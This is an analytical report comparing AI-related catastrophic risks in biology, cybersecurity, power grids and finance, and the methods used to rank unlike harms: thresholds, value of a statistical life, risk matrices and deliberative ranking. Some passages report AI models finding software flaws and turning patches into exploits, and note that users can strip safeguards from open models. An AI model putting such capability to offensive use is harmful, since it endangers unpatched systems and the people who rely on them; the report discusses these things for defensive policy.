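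Patching is the most reliable defence against cyberattacks, but it takes time. Halstead and Righetti report that when attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, users had patched 80% of servers after ten days and at least 92% after 23 days. That was probably faster than usual, because the attacks were widely known. Even at this speed, a flaw in 10 million systems would leave 2 million unpatched after ten days. AI can write patches quickly, but it can't easily speed up their installation, which may require a hospital, for example, to restart its computers at a busy time.

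Early access helps defenders find flaws. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Fourteen were serious, about a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations before any wider release. Nobody has shown that early access prevented attacks. Doing so would require knowing which flaws criminals would otherwise have found.

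Power companies have fewer tested defences. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand, and the outage ended within hours. This shows that manual operation can work, but the Ukrainian crews were used to it. A company that has automated its substations may no longer have enough people who can do it. Companies can also keep spare transformers, since a new one can take two years or more to arrive. The case for spares is strong in theory, but no cyberattack has yet destroyed enough transformers to test it.

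Financial authorities intervene in crises fairly often, so they have learned more about what works. A trading halt gives people time to check a rumour, but it can also frighten them. The usual argument for halts is the five-second one in the 2010 flash crash. China had a worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule shut the market on two of its first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators then suspended it.

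Central-bank support has a better record. In September 2022, British pension funds that needed cash started a spiral of forced sales of government bonds. The Bank of England stopped it by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks, and later sold them at a profit. If AI made a panic spread faster, a central bank might have less time to decide whether to step in. A central bank could also lend money to a bank whose records had been corrupted by attackers, but it couldn't work out whom that bank should pay.

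### What open models change

When a company releases a model openly, it can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. This weakens some defences much more than others.

The effect is clearest in biology. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers can't block misuse of a model that someone runs at home. Screening DNA orders still works, because the customer has to order from a company whichever model they used. Open models therefore make screening more valuable. They help defenders much less in biology than in cybersecurity, because a health agency can't use one to repair everyone's immune system.

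Filtering dangerous material out of training data is a possible safeguard that would stay in place after a model is released. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed that developers remove the publications most useful for causing mass death, so that models never learn what they contain. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a version of this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after a good deal of further training on dangerous texts, and filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability. But the models could still use such information if a user supplied it, so filtering helps most against people who don't know what to look for.

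In cybersecurity, open models help both defenders and attackers. A small software company can use one to check its own code for flaws without asking anyone for access, but a criminal can use it to search the same code. AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if a company never releases its model openly, defenders get only about the same head start as in GovAI's survey, which several respondents thought was too short.

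Power companies face the same attackers but often patch more slowly, because they can't easily stop a generator to update its software. They probably have more to lose from open release than large software companies do. Open release could help or harm banks overall. It helps attackers, as the Bank of England has warned, but a wider choice of models could make banks less dependent on the same few suppliers. Banks would lose that benefit if they all chose the same open model.

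*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, argues that how openly a model is released should depend on its demonstrated safety and its particular risks. This allows for differences between the risk pathways. A model that is good at finding software flaws but knows little virology might be safer to release than one with the opposite skills. The approach is hard to apply because most leading models are general-purpose and improve at both.

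### Is biology harder to defend than computers?

Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its potential for destruction and because it is hard to defend against. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. He gives cyberattacks less space because they are much less likely to kill people and because he sees "at least some hope" that defenders can keep up if they invest enough.

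Past disasters support his claim about deaths, but the evidence only partly supports his claim about how much AI helps. He writes that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial's estimate for models from the same period was 1.42 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely, though studies of written plans found larger effects.

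*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence was still too immature and speculative to show an immediate danger from AI-assisted biological attacks, and that attackers need more than knowledge. It cited a RAND experiment in which 45 people planned biological attacks in teams. The teams with a language model didn't score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

That experiment used much older models, and its result no longer holds for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models could help people with little biology training match or outperform experts on such tasks. The sceptics' other point has held up better, since the laboratory trial found no clear benefit on its main measure. Parry and colleagues' forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk when they saw this result.

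Amodei thinks the sceptics' best objection is that people disturbed enough to want mass murder may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He considers an attack unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but with millions of people able to attempt one, he sees a serious risk of a major attack within a few years.

Other well-informed people rank cyber first, usually because they expect it to cause harm sooner. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, though he was writing about finance and wasn't comparing cyber risk with biological risk. The LEAP panel expected cyberattacks and infrastructure errors to cause the first large disaster. Amodei agrees that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened while biological ones have not. The disagreement is mostly about whether to rank the nearest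 danger first or the largest.

The dispute about defence is more substantive, and the answer depends on when the defence acts. After an attack has started, Amodei is probably right. A company can restore its computers from a backup, and a software maker can fix a flaw once for every customer, but nobody can do either for a human body. Before an attack, defenders have an advantage in biology because the attacker has to obtain physical materials, while a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. The forecasts fit this view. The experts expected closed models and screening to cancel most of the added biological risk, while GovAI's respondents disagreed about how much the policies they considered would help against worms. This is weak evidence, because the worm survey didn't ask about faster patching.

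Amodei also wrote before Mythos Preview, which, according to Anthropic, has since turned 18 of 21 newly disclosed Windows flaws into working attack code, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. If that is typical, an organisation that takes a month to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that month. Large software companies are much better placed, because they can use the same AI to fix a product before they sell it. Halstead and Righetti think this could start to favour defenders after six to twelve months, as new software replaces old. They also point out that the balance between attack and defence varies by target. Microsoft's computers may therefore be easier to defend than people are, while those of a small clinic that still runs last decade's software may not be.

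Cyber defenders also get more practice. Worms were common until about 2005, and security improved after several bad ones. Biological defenders can't count on small attacks to learn from, but they can run tests. If a government made DNA screening compulsory, researchers could repeat the order for 1918 influenza DNA and count how many of the 38 suppliers still filled it.

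## Why rankings disagree and how unlike harms can be compared

Published rankings of catastrophic risks disagree partly because researchers set very different thresholds for a catastrophe and consider different time periods. These choices can change which risk ranks first even if everyone agrees on the facts. Better methods of comparison exist, but they can't supply missing evidence about how likely each event is.

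### What counted as a catastrophe

The last column of this table divides the money threshold by the death threshold, where a study has both.

| Study | Smallest event that counts | Period | Condition | Damage equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion | Five years to 2030 | No new measures, or pragmatic ones | $100,000 |
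| Forecasting Research Institute, lower threshold | 50 deaths, or $100 billion | To 2050 | None | $2 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, higher threshold | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Deaths only |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2100 | None | Deaths only |
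| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | With and without certain AI abilities | Deaths only |
| Parry and colleagues | More than 100,000 deaths, or $1 trillion | 2028 | None for the main forecast | $10 million |
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker with more than 10,000 deaths | One year | With and without an AI ability | Deaths only |
| Halstead and Righetti | Worm that costs at least $10 billion | 2026 | With and without an AI ability | Money only |
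| Lancet Commission | Usually a billion lost years of healthy life | 2025 to 2100 | None | Health only |

The researchers probably didn't intend the figures in the last column as prices for a life, but the figures affect the results. The $2 billion figure favours infrastructure failures, which were among the most common answers in that survey. At $100,000 per death, a loss of $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths, which favours cyberattacks and financial crises over pandemics.

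The implied dollar value of a casualty changes even within the Delphi study's scale. The "substantial" level ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. The "severe" level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, permanent authoritarian rule shares the top level with a million deaths, although it might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

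Different thresholds can also make experts appear to disagree more than they do. The Delphi participants gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while forecasts for AI catastrophes in the tournaments the researchers cite ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments required about 800 times as many deaths for an event to count. If an event ten times as deadly is only a fifth as likely, as in the records of past epidemics, one 800 times as deadly is roughly 100 times less likely. Applying that to the 21% would give about 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range. This is only a rough check, because a purely financial loss could meet the Delphi threshold, and experts usually give higher probabilities than superforecasters, which may explain part of the gap.

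The length of the period matters almost as much, since a steady 1% annual chance adds up to about 5% over five years but 53% over the 75 years the Lancet Commission considered.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare a pandemic with a financial crisis in one unit, economists usually convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life. This is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. As a formula,

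V = w / p

where w is what each person would pay and p is the reduction in that person's chance of dying. Economists estimate w from surveys or from the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

If each death is valued, for illustration, at $10 million, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, which is 100 times the $100 billion that the Delphi study treats as equally catastrophic. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) cite estimates that value a life at three to ten times what a person consumes in a lifetime. They note that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5% chance of dying than to avoid a 5% fall in consumption.

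A good objection to this conversion is that basing the value on consumption makes a death in a poor country count for less, because rich people can pay more for safety. The death of someone who will consume $2 million in a lifetime would be valued at $6–20 million, and that of someone who will consume $200,000 at $0.6–2 million. A government can avoid this by using one value for everybody, but that value no longer reflects what those people would pay for safety.

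The estimates also come from choices about tiny risks, and may not apply to enormous ones. At $10 million each, the lives of all 8 billion people would be worth $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, and it still leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Adding the value of lives to lost output can also count some harm twice, because what people would pay to stay alive partly reflects the income they would lose by dying. Using a single value per life also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 25, which the Lancet Commission avoids by counting years of healthy life.

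Some people object on moral grounds that money can't replace a life. The objection is reasonable, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose between preventing deaths and preventing other losses. It can make that choice more openly if analysts report deaths and damage separately, then say how high the value placed on a life would have to be to change the ranking.

### Four invented disasters

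The figures in this example are invented, and each disaster can happen at most once a year.

| | Pandemic | Worm | Blackout | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Deaths | 5 million | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| Damage | $5 trillion | $100 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected damage per year | $50 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $250 billion |
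| Expected loss with lives at $10 million each | $550 billion | $20.2 billion | $12 billion | $250 billion |
| Share of the risk that equal spending removes | 2% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Expected loss prevented | $11 billion | $6.1 billion | $6 billion | $12.5 billion |

The worm is the most likely of the four. The financial crisis has the highest expected damage, because it costs as much as the pandemic and is five times as likely. The pandemic ranks first if each life lost is valued at $10 million. But if a government can spend the same amount on any one of the four, the financial crisis ranks first again, because a larger share of its damage is preventable.

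The pandemic has a larger expected loss than the financial crisis only if a life is worth more than $4 million, and it is the better place to spend money only if a life is worth more than $11.5 million. Three economists who valued a life at $3 million, $10 million and $12 million would therefore each give a different pair of answers. The last row is just as sensitive to the probabilities. If the pandemic had a 1.2% chance instead of 1%, spending on it would prevent $13.2 billion of losses, which would put it first. Nobody can estimate the chance of a pandemic that precisely, and many of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed differed by a factor of 200 or more.

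The same four events would rank differently again under the thresholds in the first table. All four reach the top level of the Delphi scale, so a survey about the chance of a catastrophe would rank the worm first and the pandemic last. Only the pandemic would meet a threshold of 100,000 deaths, and none of the four would meet a threshold of a tenth of humanity.

### Events that overlap or cause one another

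The example gives a separate probability for each of the four disasters, which doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. If no two of them could happen in the same year, the chance of at least one would be the sum of their probabilities, 28%. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 26%. If the other three happened only in years with a worm, it would be 20%.

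Expected losses are easier to add. They come to $832 billion a year even if the disasters tend to happen together, provided that analysts count each loss once and that one disaster doesn't make another more expensive. Either condition can easily fail. If a worm caused the blackout, a cyber specialist and a grid engineer might each include the $500 billion of damage. Overlapping categories, like those in the Delphi study, make such double counting more likely.

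Links between disasters can also change where a government should spend its money. Suppose one worm in ten sets off the financial crisis. Worms would then cause a crisis in 2% of years, which is two-fifths of all crises in the example. Spending that stopped 30% of worms would also prevent 30% of the crises they cause, saving another $30 billion a year. This would bring the losses prevented to about $36 billion a year and move worms from third place to first, without any change to the figures in the table.

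### The whole risk or the part that AI adds

A similar confusion arises when one expert estimates an entire risk and another estimates only how much AI adds to it. Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.7% without AI and 1% with it. AI adds only 0.3 percentage points, even if every attacker uses it.

The number a government needs depends on the decision it is making. To decide how much vaccine capacity to build, it needs the 1% risk plus the risk of natural pandemics, because a vaccine works wherever the pathogen came from. To decide whether to restrict AI models, it needs the 0.3 points of risk they add, minus any risk they remove by helping scientists.

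Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 7% if it progresses slowly. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% and 2%, respectively. Subtracting leaves about 5% for other causes in both cases, so experts seem to expect faster AI to add danger without making other catastrophes much less likely. This calculation combines medians from different questions, so it may not match any one expert's view. The institute has left the benefits of AI to a later survey.

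### Risk grids can reverse the order

Officials often avoid such calculations by placing each risk on a grid, with one score for likelihood and another for impact. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose officials score a 1–5% chance as 3 for likelihood, a 5–25% chance as 4, and any loss from $10 billion to $100 billion as 4 for impact, then multiply the two scores. A 4% chance of losing $90 billion scores 3 × 4 = 12, and a 6% chance of losing $12 billion scores 4 × 4 = 16. The second risk ranks higher, but the first has an expected loss of $3.6 billion, five times the second's $720 million.

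*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a grid from an American military standard that reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards. Cox also found that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more frequent risks tend to be less severe, decisions based on a grid can be worse than random. The invented disasters broadly fit that pattern, since the worm is the most likely and does the least damage. If every loss of $100 billion or more had the top impact score, the pandemic and the blackout would tie below the worm, although the pandemic's expected loss is about 46 times the blackout's.

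Grids are popular because they are quick and easy to explain, and they can do less harm if officials design them carefully. If each level covers a tenfold range and officials add the scores instead of multiplying them, a risk with a higher score can still be smaller than one with a lower score, but only by less than a factor of ten. This holds only if the top level has an upper limit, unlike "more than a million deaths". Even then, two risks with the same score could differ almost a hundredfold.

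### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Even with perfect estimates, it can be a mistake to assess each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck show that this is so when catastrophes, or the measures against them, are large enough to change how rich a society is. They reason from the fact that losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Preventing one catastrophe leaves people richer in the future, so they have less to gain from preventing the next. Paying for prevention also leaves them less to spend, so each further payment hurts more.

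In their simplest example, a society consumes one unit now and expects to consume one unit later. Two catastrophes are certain to happen before then, and each would halve later consumption. The society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption in both periods. Its welfare is

W = −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁)

where C₀ is consumption now and C₁ is consumption later. A number closer to zero is better.

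| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, the society does best by preventing only one, even though it would give up as much as 40% to prevent just one of them. It would give up at most 60% to prevent both, not 80%. If it faced only one catastrophe, it would give up only 33% to prevent it. The second threat raises the value of preventing the first because it would leave people poorer and therefore less able to bear another loss.

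Preventing the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the others can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, in which preventing the first has a benefit far above its cost and preventing either of the others has a benefit only somewhat above its cost. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but its best choice overall is to prevent the second and third and not the first.

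Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers: a "mega-virus", a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assumed a mega-virus would strike once every 50 years on average, do harm equivalent to losing about 17% of consumption, and cost 2% of consumption to prevent. They assumed a bioterrorist attack would happen twice as often but do harm equivalent to losing about 3% of consumption, and would cost 3% of consumption to prevent.

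With moderate risk aversion, the best choice was to prevent everything except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With stronger risk aversion, the best choice included preventing the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms, even though preventing either of those two would be worth more than its cost if assessed alone. Preventing the mega-virus was part of the best choice for every combination of risk aversion and patience that Martin and Pindyck plotted. This supports giving pandemics high priority, but only weakly, because they call their estimates speculative and largely illustrative. Their list also omits cyberattacks, blackouts and financial crises.

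Ordinary cost-benefit analysis should still work for most proposed defences against AI catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck accept it for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them, and screening DNA orders or storing spare transformers would cost far less than 1% of a country's consumption. Their argument would matter much more for a long halt to AI development, which might cost several percent. Their method can also handle a defence against two dangers, such as faster patching against both worms and grid attacks, by adding the dangers' rates and treating them as one.

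### Ranking risks through discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which ranks risks without putting a price on a life. They designed it for environmental policy after a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency found that officials too often considered each risk in isolation. In 2012, Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis applied it to ten threats to homeland security in workshops with 26 members of the public.

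The participants first read a four-page summary of each threat, which covered 17 attributes such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event, economic damage and the quality of scientific understanding. Each person ranked the threats, then ranked the attributes by importance. The researchers calculated the threat ranking implied by those priorities, and the participants considered why it differed from their own. Each group then discussed the threats and agreed on a ranking, but individuals could depart from it in their final answers.

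On average, the participants ranked pandemic influenza first, anthrax attacks ninth and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure last. They cared most about the number of deaths, both in the worst event and in an average year. The average correlation between two members' rankings rose in every group, from 0.15–0.44 at the start to 0.54–0.77 at the end. But the three groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, third and sixth, mostly because people disagreed about how likely it was.

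This method makes it easier to see whether people disagree about facts or values, which an ordinary survey often leaves unclear. Its results still depend on the summaries. For example, cyberattacks came last using estimates from 2012, so their ranking is weak evidence about attacks with today's AI. The participants were also a small group who mostly answered online advertisements, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse the first threat is than the second. To use the method for the four pathways, researchers would need to estimate the probability of an AI-driven financial crisis, and nobody has published a good estimate.

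The US Department of Homeland Security has used a version of the method for threats as different as terrorism, smuggling and invasive species. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the aim was to agree on which threats stood out. That is more realistic than a complete ranking when the estimates are this rough. Under a contract with the department, RAND has also drawn on research into the method for a national assessment of threats and hazards.

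### Pairing scenarios with estimates

Deliberation helps people weigh the events on a list, but it can't add events nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose to extend the list by having their separate groups of scenario writers and insurance underwriters work in repeated rounds. After each round, the organisers combine the underwriters' estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another scenario.

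Their model shows how much an analyst can miss by relying mainly on history. If an imagined event happens at a yearly rate λ and costs ξ on average, and the analyst takes it into account with probability π, then on average the analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

The invented blackout has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause $500 billion of damage, so its expected damage is $10 billion a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of considering it would underestimate that figure by $7 billion on average. Writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, because other analysts may gradually think of the same dangers on their own.

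Specific scenarios also reduce overlap, because it is much easier to tell whether two detailed scenarios describe the same event than whether "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" do. But underwriters would need a great many scenarios to cover even one pathway, or would have to let each scenario represent a group of similar events. Those groups could overlap too, depending on where underwriters drew the boundaries.

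The estimates are also hard to correct, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no real disaster to compare them with. They allow for errors in their model but assume that these average out to zero. If all the underwriters shared a mistaken belief about how quickly a worm could spread, more rounds would make their estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Analysts who had worked through hundreds of scenarios might also become too confident that they had thought of everything.

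Even reliable estimates of this kind might not settle how a pandemic compares with a financial crisis. In the US government exercise that Carpenter and colleagues use as their model, insurers were asked about property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs. An underwriter who estimated only those losses for a pandemic would leave out most of the harm from the deaths, and someone would still have to decide how much the deaths should count.
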